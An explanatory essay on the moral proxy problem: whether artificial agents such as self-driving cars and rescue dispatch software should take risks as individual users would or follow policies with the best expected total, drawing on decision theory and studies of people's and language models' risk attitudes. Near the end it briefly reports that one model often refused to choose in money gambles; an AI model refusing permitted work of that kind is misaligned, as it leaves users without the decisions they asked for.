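# The moral proxy problem: should artificial agents decide for individual users or for society as a whole?

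## What the moral proxy problem is

The moral proxy problem is the question of which humans artificial agents, such as self-driving cars and automated dispatch systems, act on behalf of when they make risky moral choices in place of humans. A rescue case shows how the answer can change what the machine should do. Two fatal accidents have happened at once, and a computer must decide where to send a rescue centre's only team. Sending the team to Accident 1 will save one person for certain. Sending it to Accident 2 has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The accidents don't differ in any other morally relevant way.

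A human dispatcher might well send the team to Accident 1, to be sure of saving somebody. But the company that writes the software for many rescue centres, or the regulator that approves it, sets a policy for many accidents, and over enough of them, trying to save the three will almost certainly save more people. The philosopher Johanna Thoma named the problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) and used cases like this one to explain it.

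Thoma defines a moral proxy as an artificial agent that makes morally significant decisions on behalf of humans and is not itself morally responsible for them. Her examples are self-driving cars, trading programs in financial markets, robot teachers and "nursebots", which help to look after patients. All of them gather information and act on it without continuous human input, but none is advanced enough to be responsible for what it does, so the responsibility falls to some human. Thoma groups the humans who might bear it by how many choices they control. A low-level agent is an individual user of an artificial agent, or the kind of person or local body whose individual decisions it takes over, such as a car owner, a dispatcher or a local authority with an automated health system. A high-level agent is a designer, distributor or regulator who can control the choices of many artificial agents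 at once.

On the low-level response to the problem, the artificial agent should consider each choice separately, as the low-level agent would have. On the high-level response, it should choose based on the expected total effect of one policy across all the agents that follow that policy.

Before automation, hardly anyone could make the high-level choice. Legislators have little control over what a driver does in the second before a crash, and people readily excuse a driver who had no time to think. Designers of automated cars, however, have time to think and must specify the car's response in advance.

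### Earlier forms of the question

The term comes from medicine by way of engineering ethics. In healthcare, a moral proxy is a person, often a relative, who makes decisions for a patient who cannot make them. *Technology as moral proxy* (Millar, 2014) extended the idea to artefacts. It argued that when the way a device works settles a moral question that comes up in its use, people can and should regard the device as a proxy acting for somebody. An implanted heart defibrillator, for example, carries out a decision to resuscitate the patient when it is switched on and a decision not to when it is switched off, and somebody chose the setting. A magazine version, *Technology as Moral Proxy* (Millar, 2015), contrasted this with the common view that tools are morally neutral and that only the people around them deserve moral scrutiny. Millar's dissertation, *Technological Moral Proxies and the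 Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making In Robotics*, used the norms for healthcare proxies to judge other machines that make ethical decisions for their users.

In *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, a seminar talk on the paper while it was still in progress, Thoma credits the term to Millar. A healthcare proxy stands in for one patient, whose own body is at stake, so by analogy a machine would stand in for its user. Thoma does not adopt this answer. The rescue centre's choice affects the people in the two accidents, and neither the dispatcher nor the software company is one of them.

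Philosophers who write about self-driving car crashes had met the same difficulty. Many were applying moral theories to decide what a car should do when it cannot avoid hitting someone. According to Thoma, Nyholm (2018) pointed out in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* that they first had to settle who the relevant moral agent was. Researchers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human values, face a version of the problem too, since they must decide whose values to use when reasonable people disagree.

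*Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer 2019), a computer science paper, examines where one artificial agent ends and another begins. If a manufacturer updates the software in all its cars together, using data that some of the cars recorded, it is awkward to think of each car as containing its own agent. Yet an owner may expect her car to have its own agent, one that puts her safety first and keeps her location private. The boundary can also differ by purpose. For example, cars could make selfish decisions but share all their data, or make altruistic decisions but share little. So whether each user has a separate agent is partly up to the designer, and a system that spans a whole fleet can hardly be a proxy for any single owner.

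AI agents that copy themselves make the boundary harder to draw. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, the copies bring in other companies' models, and three months later the FBI asks the householder about unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network. The article distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which picks out separate AI agents as stable units with coherent goals. Tying the action to a human would help the FBI, but it would not settle whether the assistant should have chosen as this householder would have or followed a policy that its developer could defend for all householders.

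### Framing a decision and answering for it

Thoma separates two reasons someone might want an answer to the moral proxy problem. One is decision structuring, which means settling whose decision it is and how many choices it covers before working out what to do. The other is responsibility, which includes the duty to oversee an artificial agent and the duty to answer for harm afterwards, for instance by paying compensation.

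Between 2016 and 2020 the Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected people's responses to dilemmas such as whether a self-driving car should crash and kill its passengers or swerve and kill bystanders. In a 2021 blog post, Thoma observes that its researchers took for granted that the right problem to study has the same scope as the one human drivers used to face, which involves one car in one crash. They could instead have asked how all cars should behave across thousands of crashes.

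People tend to frame a choice from the standpoint of whoever is responsible for it. If owners can adjust their car's moral priorities through personalisable settings, the choice is theirs, and so is most of the responsibility. But a choice can also be framed from the standpoint of users who aren't mainly responsible for it. Suppose the designers do their best to work out what users would want on reflection, build that into the car, and give the users no controls. The framing is low-level, since the car decides each case as its user would. The users never had any say over the programming, though, and Thoma thinks most of the responsibility might still lie with the designers.

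Thoma argues that, because of risk, it can matter in practice whether an artificial agent decides for individual users or for society, even when the agents' choices do not affect one another. When choices do interact, the two approaches may agree. Coordinated driving can prevent traffic jams, for example, so car owners may prefer a common rule and could end up endorsing the same program as regulators. When cars do not affect one another, it might seem that a choice that is right once is right a thousand times. But in the rescue case, the dispatcher and the regulator can reasonably want different things, even though what happens at one accident has no effect on the odds or the outcome at any other and a cautious dispatcher therefore gains nothing from a common rule. Explaining why requires some decision theory.

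### Expected value, utility and caution

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Accident 1 has an expected value of one life saved. Accident 2 has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 lives saved. Risk neutrality means choosing the option with the highest expected value, however widely its outcomes are spread, so a risk-neutral centre sends the team to Accident 2. It would do the same if the chance of saving three were only 34%, because 0.34 × 3 is 1.02, which is still more than one. Thoma finds it very hard to see what would be wrong with saving the one person for certain at those odds.

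People are often cautious about money too. Offer someone a choice between a sure £100 and a 50% chance of £300. The gamble has an expected value of £150, yet a person may sensibly take the £100. The usual explanation is diminishing marginal utility: the more money someone already has, the less another pound adds. Expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of rational choice under risk, has room for this, because it averages the utilities of outcomes and not the sums of money:

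EU(a) = Σ p(x | a) × u(x)

Here a is an act, x is each of its possible outcomes, p(x | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does a, and u(x) is its utility. On this theory, a rational agent chooses an act with the highest total. In the talk, Thoma works through the example with a utility equal to the square root of the money. The sure £100 has a utility of 10. The £300 has a utility of 17.32, so a 50% chance of it has an expected utility of only 8.66. The agent therefore chooses the sure £100, because moving up from £100 to £300 would add only 7.32 to its utility, less than the 10 it would lose by falling from £100 to nothing.

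The same device gives an odd result when applied to lives. If the utility of a rescue is the square root of the number of people saved, saving one person for certain has an expected utility of 1 and the chance of saving three has 0.87, so Accident 1 is the better choice. But on that scale the second and third people together add only 0.73, less than the first person alone. Anyone who thinks that all three lives matter equally has to reject this as a measure of value. A dispatcher who thinks so and still prefers Accident 1 shows pure risk aversion, because she values every unit of the good equally but accepts less expected value for a safer option.

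Whether expected utility theory permits pure risk aversion depends on what utility is. On what Thoma calls the substantive reading, utility measures value itself, or how far an outcome satisfies the agent's goals. The theory then rules out caution about value, so the dispatcher is irrational. On the formal reading, popular among economists, utilities are just numbers that represent a person's preferences, provided those preferences meet the theory's consistency conditions. The square root in the rescue case would then represent the dispatcher's caution, without implying that any life matters less. Some decision theorists alter the theory instead. Under Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a rational agent may give worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would.

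### Why an artificial agent is risk neutral by default

Designers who build artificial agents in the standard way assume the substantive reading, usually without saying so. They begin with an objective function, a rule that scores outcomes by how well they meet the agent's goals. A self-driving car's score might rise with a quick arrival and fall with fuel use, collisions and injuries, each weighted by how much it matters. The designers then program or train the car to take the action with the highest expected score. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI similarly defines a rational agent as one that selects the action with the best expected result on its performance measure.

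An agent that maximizes its average score is risk neutral, because an average ignores how widely the possible scores are spread. Suppose one action is certain to score 10 and another has an even chance of scoring 0 or 20. Both average 10, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. If the 20 becomes 21, it must choose the gamble. The agent can still be cautious about fuel or money if its designers believe that further units matter less and build that belief into the score, but it cannot be cautious about the score itself. Designers could make it cautious about rescues by scoring three rescues at less than twice the value of one, but the score would then misstate what they think lives are worth.

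Thoma sets aside a separate objection to relying on expected utility, which concerns fairness. If one of two people must be harmed, the expected utility is the same whether the agent picks a victim or tosses a coin, but the coin toss seems fairer. In the rescue case, she assumes that the centre cannot randomise, so that only attitudes to risk are in dispute.

Her companion case, Changing Lanes, has no certain option. A self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway is approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. Another car, carrying two people, is coming up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it will kill the person at the roadside. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a collision that kills the two people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. The expected number of deaths is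 0.003 if the car stays and 0.002 if it changes lanes, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma believes that many people, even with time to reflect, would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

Preferring to stay in lane takes more caution than the cautious choice in the rescue case. Staying in lane is three times as likely to kill somebody, so in terms of expected utility, a driver who prefers it must treat two deaths as more than three times as bad as one. The dispatcher only has to treat three rescues as less than twice as good as one. Thoma offers both verdicts as intuitions, without a survey of drivers or dispatchers, and the rescue verdict is easier to accept. Her argument requires only that caution be reasonable in some cases.

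If artificial agents choose as the individuals they replace could reasonably choose, they will sometimes take the safer option, and across many such choices more people will almost certainly die than if the agents followed the policy with the best expected total. But under that policy, drivers and dispatchers will have to accept machines that take gambles they would have refused, and reasonably could have.

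## The case for deciding as the individual user would

The case for the low-level response starts with the claim that if a reasonable dispatcher could send the rescue team to either accident, a designer who makes every rescue computer gamble is overruling people who made no mistake. Thoma gives most of the arguments for this response, though she doesn't ultimately endorse it.

### Reasonable disagreement about risk

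The disagreement is clearest in a choice that affects only the chooser. In Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a patient with a life-threatening condition can choose between two treatments. The first will certainly shorten her life by two years. The second has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all. The second treatment's average loss is 1.8 years, so a risk-neutral patient takes it. Another patient who values every year of life equally may still give up two years to rule out losing 18. It is hard to call either patient irrational.

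A dispatcher needs little caution to prefer saving one person for certain over a chance of saving three. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) describes agents who multiply a possible benefit by a weight r(p) that depends on its probability p. Each agent has her own function r, and a risk-neutral agent uses r(p) = p. The chance of saving three people is then worth r(p) × 3 to the dispatcher, so she prefers to save one for certain if r(p) is less than a third. When p is 50%, her weight has to be below a third instead of a half. Buchak's sample cautious agent, who squares probabilities, gives it a weight of a quarter, so the gamble is worth only 0.75 of a life. When p is 34%, the dispatcher only has to lower the weight from 0.34 to below 0.333. Anyone who says that she must gamble even at 34% has to hold that very slight caution about lives is a mistake.

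Some caution is still excessive. Buchak argues that an attitude to risk can be coherent without being reasonable. A person who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, but she gives the worst case too much importance. Buchak does not think anyone can say exactly where caution becomes unreasonable.

Choosing the safer option requires more caution in Changing Lanes than in the rescue case, so Changing Lanes may lie nearer to that boundary. If a driver squares probabilities, the weighted loss is about 0.006 lives for staying in lane and about 0.004 for changing lanes, so he changes lanes, as a risk-neutral car would. He would stay in lane only if his risk function gave much more weight to very unlikely disasters.

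A reader commenting on Thoma's 2021 blog post raised a different difficulty. If a dispatcher may reasonably choose either accident, a designer can't tell from her standpoint which choice to build in. Defenders of the low-level response can answer that the designer shouldn't be the one to decide.

### Liberal neutrality and moral closeness

That answer rests on liberal neutrality, the principle that governments and other powerful bodies should not impose one view on matters about which reasonable people disagree. Following John Rawls, Thoma describes such matters as political rather than moral problems. The task is to treat people fairly even though they will keep disagreeing. One way is to leave some decisions to each individual, as a machine that follows its user's settings would. Another is to find a common rule that everybody has reason to accept, but a cautious dispatcher has no reason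 to accept a rule that makes her computer gamble.

Neutrality protects people's goals, but it is less clear that it also protects their attitudes to risk. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma argues that this depends on what attitudes to risk are. Some decision theorists think that people value chances for their own sake. If so, a designer who overrides a person's caution takes away something that person values, even if the gamble pays off. Buchak instead treats an attitude to risk as a way of pursuing one's goals. On that view, a risk-neutral computer still serves a cautious dispatcher's goal of saving lives, but in a different way than the dispatcher would.

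Thoma compares such an attitude to a shopper's habit of always taking the left-hand one of two identical lettuces, which nobody who shops for him has to respect. Caution about lives seems more important than the lettuce habit, and it may be part of a person's character. But Thoma points out that a cautious person might tolerate, or even want, a more daring representative. Neutrality is a reason to prefer the low-level response only if people's caution deserves protection in its own right, which is still disputed.

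Thoma's other consideration is moral closeness. The owner of a self-driving car decides to put it on the road. She may be inside it when it hits someone, and she will have to live with the memory. Manufacturers often expect her to supervise it too. She may well feel responsible for what it does, and Thoma thinks this is a considerable burden if she had no control and nobody even tried to make the car reflect her judgement. In her seminar talk, however, Thoma said it was unclear whether feeling responsible means that users are responsible.

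The philosopher Luc Bovens gives such feelings more weight. He thinks it can be reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, because the chooser does not want a terrible outcome to "happen on my watch". Thoma replies that if the chooser's distress matters, it should count as one of the bad outcomes, and then the choice is no longer purely for the other person's sake. If the feelings instead mean that choosers may apply their own attitude to risk, it's unclear why only cautious choosers should be allowed to. The people trapped at Accident 2 could also object that their chance of rescue should not depend on what a dispatcher finds bearable.

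### The charge of paternalism

Advocates of personalisable settings usually argue more directly that fixed settings are paternalistic. Millar, for example, wanted designers to leave such choices to users where they reasonably could. The complaint is familiar from medicine, where the patient bears the risk. Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients?* describes Nicholas Makins's argument that doctors should consider their patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about outcomes.

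Thoma objects that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs. The two responses to the moral proxy problem disagree about whether the choice belongs to the user, so the charge of paternalism assumes what it is supposed to prove.

It is also doubtful that the choice is the user's to make when other people bear the risk. A speed limit that protects pedestrians isn't paternalistic towards drivers. In Changing Lanes the car's own passenger is safe either way, and the dispatcher is nowhere near the accidents. In the talk, Thoma allows that imposing one attitude to risk where several are reasonable might still be a kind of paternalism. But this, too, assumes that the user was entitled to apply her own attitude to other people's lives. The charge of paternalism is stronger when the user bears the risk herself, as when a nursebot has to decide whether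 its owner's symptoms justify calling a nurse.

### How designers could follow the user's judgement

The most direct method is to let users choose the setting themselves. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a dial for self-driving cars with three settings. On "altruist", the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and on "egoist" it does the reverse. On "impartial", it counts everybody equally and minimises deaths. Users could change the setting from trip to trip, for example when they have a child on board.

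Since real crashes involve probabilities, Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous version. The passenger's life gets a weight between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets the remainder. Suppose the passenger chooses 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for a pedestrian. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death, which gives 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for going straight, so it swerves. If the danger to the pedestrian falls to 70%, the second figure drops to 0.28 and the car goes straight. A car that gave both lives equal weight would still swerve, because 50% is less than 70%.

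This dial would make no difference to either of Thoma's cases. It adjusts whose life counts for more, and when no passenger is in danger, Contissa and colleagues' car minimises deaths at every setting. The calculation is also risk neutral, because it multiplies harms by their unweighted probabilities. Thoma notes that advocates of personalisable ethics settings usually leave out adjustable attitudes to risk. If reasonable people differ in how cautious they are, users would need a second dial for risk, which might set Buchak's function r.

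Designers could instead ask the public, as the Moral Machine experiment did. Its crash scenarios varied who would die, including how many people and whether they were children. The researchers hoped the answers could inform how designers program artificial agents.

However, every outcome in the scenarios was certain, so a visitor could show that she would rather save children than adults, but not whether she would give up some expected lives for a safer option. Thoma also questions how reliable people's judgements are about situations they have never had to think through. She expects that answers to a similar survey that included risk would not be perfectly risk neutral, and that machines built to follow them would sometimes have to be cautious.

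Even a better survey would be hard to reconcile with liberal neutrality. If designers build in the most common answer, every user gets it, including those who reasonably disagree. The survey's framing would be low-level, because respondents judge one crash at a time, but individual users would still not decide for themselves.

A third method is to default to caution when designers don't know a user's attitude to risk. In Buchak's example, an acquaintance has shoulder pain that is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and give mild relief for a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks you should apply ice, even if you would use heat on yourself, because you can't subject him to a risk you're not sure he would take. Her Risk Principle says to follow a person's own attitude to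 risk when you know it, and otherwise to assume the most cautious attitude within reason.

Choosing a risk for someone is different from guessing their tastes. If you are buying ice cream for the acquaintance, it helps to know that most people prefer chocolate. But Buchak thinks that if a sizeable minority would refuse to risk the heat, you should not be swayed by learning that most people would risk it, because you owe a stronger justification to a person who ends up badly off than to one who ends up fairly well off. On this view, a survey that finds the majority's attitude to risk is the wrong guide to choosing for a stranger.

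Other philosophers doubt that caution is always the right default. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to take a riskier option for someone else even when it doesn't have the best expected result. This seems easiest to justify when all the options are bad, for instance when a gamble is the person's only chance of a minimally decent life.

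Thoma suggests the cautious default as an attractive principle for artificial agents whose users' attitudes to risk are unknown. But the acquaintance with the sore shoulder will feel the pain himself, while the dispatcher will not be hurt whichever accident she chooses. If the principle protects people who bear risks, it should apply to the accident victims, but applying it to them doesn't settle where to send the team. However cautious the three people at Accident 2 are, they would rather have a 50% chance of rescue than none, and the person at Accident 1 would rather have the team come to her. To support sending the team to Accident 1, the principle has to protect the dispatcher from having her computer take a gamble she would have refused, and her claim to that protection is weaker than the acquaintance's claim not to be hurt.

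### What people choose when lives are at stake

This case assumes that people have attitudes to risk that a machine could follow. The best-known evidence on choices about lives comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose to save the 200. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

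*(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports the same pattern in four experiments in Norway with 1,337 participants, including financial advisers and hospital leaders. The problems copied the structure of the disease problem but concerned pensions, layoffs and pay. In all four experiments, participants took more risks when the problem described losses than when it described gains. Each participant answered both versions, so the same people changed their preferences with the wording.

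The disease problem closely resembles the 34% version of the rescue case, since both offer a choice between a certain rescue and roughly a one-third chance of saving three times as many people. The first group's answers suggest that most people would choose Accident 1 at those odds. But if there is one victim at Accident 1 and three at Accident 2, sending the team to Accident 1 can also be described as a choice in which three people will certainly die, and that description may well make the gamble more popular.

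The answers are weaker evidence about the version with a 50% chance. In the disease problem, both programmes save 200 people on average, so choosing the safe one loses no expected lives. In the 50% version, choosing Accident 1 saves half a life fewer on average, and people who prefer the safe option when the averages are equal might not prefer it then.

The disease problem does not support Thoma's prediction about Changing Lanes. Her case is already about deaths, and people tend to accept a wider spread of outcomes when they think about deaths, which here would mean changing lanes. The comparison is loose, though, because neither lane involves a certain death and the probabilities are tiny.

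Dispatchers and drivers also choose for strangers, and people might be more careful with strangers' lives than with their own. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between choices for oneself and for others. But people were more cautious for others in medical decisions and more daring for others in decisions about personal relationships. Mayiwar found almost no difference between choosing for oneself and for a client or colleague.

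The medical result somewhat supports a cautious rescue computer. But a doctor usually weighs a patient's possible gain against the same patient's possible loss, while the dispatcher must choose between different people. By contrast, an experiment in *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2017) found that people choosing between risky and sure options came closer to risk neutrality for a stranger than for themselves or a friend. If dispatchers behaved like this, a computer that copied their choices for strangers would be less cautious than one that copied their choices for themselves. The 2019 analysis grouped its studies into financial, medical and interpersonal decisions, so it provides little evidence about a driver choosing between lanes.

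Defenders of the low-level response can reply that only considered judgement counts. Thoma's claim is about what people would choose with time to reflect, and a preference that reverses when the wording changes from "saved" to "die" is hardly considered. Someone who notices that the two descriptions are equivalent will have to settle on one answer, and some people may settle on the cautious one. That would be enough for the argument from reasonable disagreement, which does not require most people to be cautious.

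However, anyone who gives this reply can no longer rely on the easy evidence that people are cautious about lives, or use quick answers to an online survey to guide design. Personalisable settings look better because users can take their time over them, but someone still has to write the menu's descriptions of the risks. If the same owner would pick a cautious setting when the menu is worded in terms of lives saved and a risky one when it is worded in terms of deaths, then whoever writes the menu has partly made the choice for her.

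## The case for deciding over all the agents at once

The case for the high-level response rests on the fact that a policy's overall results are roughly predictable when it governs many risky choices. For example, a company that writes the software for a hundred rescue centres can work out in advance roughly how many people each policy will save.

### A hundred rescues under one policy

Thoma imagines a high-level agent that has to decide a hundred instances of the rescue case at once. She assumes that the instances are independent, so success at one accident doesn't make success at another more or less likely, and that the agent knows the probabilities. She also assumes that the agent must make the same choice every time, so it can only send every team to Accident 1 or every team to Accident 2.

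Always choosing Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing Accident 2 saves three people for each attempt that succeeds, and on average 50 attempts succeed, which saves 150. The risky policy saves fewer people than the safe one only if 33 or fewer attempts succeed, because 33 × 3 is 99. The probability of that is about 0.04%, the same as getting at most 33 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. Thoma correctly puts the chance at below 0.5%, but it is about a tenth of that, which makes her case stronger.

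The chance of doing worse falls quickly as the number of rescues grows:

| Number of rescues | Saved by the safe policy | Saved on average by the risky policy | Chance that the risky policy saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 6% |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |

The chance that the risky policy saves fewer lives falls as the number of rescues grows, because the policy's average advantage grows faster than its spread. Each extra rescue adds half a life to the advantage. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, grows only with the square root of the number of rescues. With 10 rescues, the advantage is 5 lives and the standard deviation is 4.7, so ordinary bad luck can wipe out the gain. With 100 rescues, the advantage is 50 lives and the standard deviation is only 15.

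The risky policy does much less well in the version where Accident 2 offers only a 34% chance of saving three people. Over 100 rescues, it saves 102 people on average but still has about a 46% chance of saving fewer than the safe policy. That chance falls to about 8% after 10,000 rescues and to 1% only after around 27,000. So in the version where caution seems easiest to defend, a high-level agent needs to control a very large number of rescues before it can be nearly sure of doing better with the risky policy.

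A low chance of doing worse may not persuade everyone. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, points out that cautious people give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, so telling them that a bad outcome is improbable may beg the question. But a moderately cautious designer would still choose the risky policy in the 50% version. Buchak's sample agent, who squares the chance of reaching each possible total, refuses a single gamble but values a hundred of them together at about 142 lives, well above the 100 that the safe policy saves. Her valuation stays high because the chance of saving at least 100 people is so close to 1 that squaring barely lowers it. She would prefer the risky policy for as few as three rescues. In the 34% version, she would need about 1,600 rescues.

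A designer who looked only at the worst possible outcome would still choose the safe policy, since all hundred attempts could fail, but few people are that cautious. The economist Paul Samuelson raised a further question in 1963: whether orthodox expected utility theory lets one person refuse a single gamble and accept a long series of them.

### A hundred thousand lane choices

Thoma does the same with Changing Lanes, using 100,000 independent instances. On average, 300 people die if every car stays in its lane and 200 die if every car changes lanes. She puts the chance of fewer than 250 deaths at less than 0.1% if the cars all stay in lane, and the chance of more than 250 deaths at about 0.7% if they all change. The first figure should be about 0.14%, but the difference doesn't affect her argument.

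If the dangers in the two lanes are independent, changing lanes has about a one in ten thousand chance of causing more deaths in total than staying.

Because deaths are so rare in this case, near-certainty takes many more repetitions than in the rescue case. Over 1,000 lane choices, the expected number of deaths is three from staying in lane and two from changing lanes, and changing lanes still has about a 27% chance of killing more people. Over 10,000 choices, that chance falls to roughly one in ten. A firm testing a few cars could not be nearly certain that changing lanes would save lives overall, but a regulator setting a rule for a national fleet might be.

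### What designers control

Thoma's main argument for the high-level response is that designers actually face the compound choice. When they specify how a car should weigh a collision in one lane against a collision in the other, they fix what every car with that software will do. To build cars that imitate cautious drivers, they would have to disregard the totals they can foresee across all those cars, which Thoma said in her seminar talk might be very hard. She compares their position with that of an owner whose car makes choices the owner finds reckless, since either design involves someone in choices that seem wrong to them.

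Some evidence suggests that automation turns varied human choices into something close to a single policy. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min et al., 2026) tested six language models and 100 people on tasks in drone navigation, hospital triage and investment, asking each participant how dangerous a situation was and what to do about it. Among situations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated as similarly dangerous, it made its most common decision 99.7% of the time. Grok 4, the least consistent model, did so 80% of the time. The models' attitudes to risk also covered a narrower range than people's. If a hundred hospitals replaced their triage staff with one of the more consistent models, they would adopt nearly the same attitude to risk, even if no one had planned it.

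In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) similarly expect a few companies and models to dominate at first, so a handful of developers would in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make.

The argument from control shows that designers bring about the total, however, not that they should base their choices on it. Designers could also let each user set the level of risk. Thoma's third assumption would then no longer hold, because different rescue centres could choose differently. Defenders of the high-level response can answer that somebody still has to decide whether to offer the setting, and can estimate beforehand how many lives will be lost as a result. The designers would no longer make each choice, but they would knowingly allow the loss. If they are also accountable for the harm, as an argument from moral luck suggests, it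 is harder to ask them to ignore it.

### Risk neutrality as the default in AI

Designers who follow the standard approach already build in the risk neutrality that the high-level response recommends, because definitions of rationality like Russell and Norvig's don't account for how cautious the user is. Thoma thinks such strict neutrality is generally plausible only when someone decides over many cases, so she calls the standard approach "in a sense, a tacit endorsement of the high-level response". It is tacit because a designer can adopt the usual mathematics without thinking about the agents' combined results.

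Developers of language models use the same mathematics. After a model's initial training, they commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring system rates them and training makes highly rated responses more likely. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) gives the objective as an average, which in simplified form is:

J = (1/N) Σ E[r(xᵢ, y)] − penalty

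Here xᵢ is one of N prompts, y is a response, r is the score and E is the average over the responses the model might give. The penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. Training therefore averages over the possible responses to each prompt and then over all the prompts, so a high score on one response or prompt can make up for a low score on another. The compound choice works the same way, since the designer accepts failures at some accidents for a better total.

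Developers can train models to maximise something other than the average score, so risk neutrality in training is a choice. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an objective with an adjustable number, β. When β is close to zero, training maximises the average score. A large negative β makes training focus on the worst score, and a large positive β on the best. The paper uses a positive β to encourage models to try unusual solutions. *RiskPO* (2025) proposes a risk-averse objective instead. Both methods are meant to make models better at solving problems, not to match a user's caution.

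A model trained to maximise its average score might also learn to be cautious about money or lives, if the scoring system favours cautious answers. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested how models behave in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. In one experiment, they offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller sure amount, and found the sure amount at which each model stopped gambling. GPT-4.1 stopped at about 7.6 tokens, and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which counts as risk neutral on their scale. They think newer models are closer to neutral because those models more often calculate the expected value and go by the result.

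Mikaelson and colleagues also asked nine models to choose for a human by estimating what that person would prefer, which is close to what the low-level response requires. Four of the nine, including GPT-5.6 Sol, chose much as they did for themselves. Claude Opus 5 was more careful when choosing for a human, taking the sure amount once it reached about 8 tokens, compared with 9.1 when choosing for itself.

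So the default varies. In gambles over money, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 became more cautious as the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, as people tend to. Claude Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and often refused to choose. The experiments used even odds and mostly concerned tokens, money and other resources, so they don't show how these models would dispatch a rescue team. But they suggest that many models would need deliberate adjustment before they could act for a cautious user.

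### Whether cautious users would want a common rule

Thoma argues that it is consistent to approve of both a dispatcher who saves one person for certain and a regulator who makes every rescue computer gamble, because the two face different choices. The dispatcher is deciding a single rescue, while the regulator is deciding a hundred together.

This reply doesn't cover users who make the same kind of choice often. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse to play once but would be more willing to play 100 times, when the chance of losing money overall is about 7%. If AI agents let people make many more such bets, even cautious people may have reason to act more neutrally toward risk. Thoma accepts that users who often face the same risk may have reason to be neutral about it, but her own cases are rare and serious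 for any one person.

She also does not think that cautious users need a regulator to solve a coordination problem for them. Car owners can face such a problem, because if they all set their cars to protect passengers first, they may all be worse off than if every car were more altruistic. They therefore have reason to accept a rule that binds everyone. A common rule for rescues offers the dispatcher no such benefit and only forces her to take a gamble she would have refused.

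Zhao's argument challenges this claim. He argues that if cautious people thought about everyone's decisions together, all but the most extremely cautious would want everyone to take the option with the higher expected value. If each of them plays safe anyway, the combined result is one that they all consider much worse. He therefore thinks that each person should follow the rule she would want everyone to follow. Someone who plays safe while wanting others to gamble is making an exception for herself, even though her position is no different from theirs.

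Whether Zhao's argument applies to the dispatcher depends on what she is cautious about. Suppose she cares about the total number of lives saved at all hundred centres and squares probabilities as Buchak's agent does. If the other 99 centres play safe, she values gambling at 99.75 lives and playing safe at 100, so she plays safe too. But she assigns a value of about 142 lives to a policy on which all hundred gamble. This dispatcher does face a coordination problem, and she should welcome a rule that solves it.

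If she instead wants to be sure of saving somebody at the accidents she is responsible for, the total saved elsewhere doesn't give her that assurance, and Thoma's claim stands. This seems the more natural description of a dispatcher who chooses Accident 1. But she then has to explain why someone who values all lives equally should ignore what happens at other accidents, and her best explanation is probably that those accidents are not hers to decide.

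### The cost of following cautious users

Over enough cautious choices, the low-level response almost certainly leads to a worse total outcome. On average, each cautious rescue choice loses half a life, and every thousand cautious lane choices lose one life.

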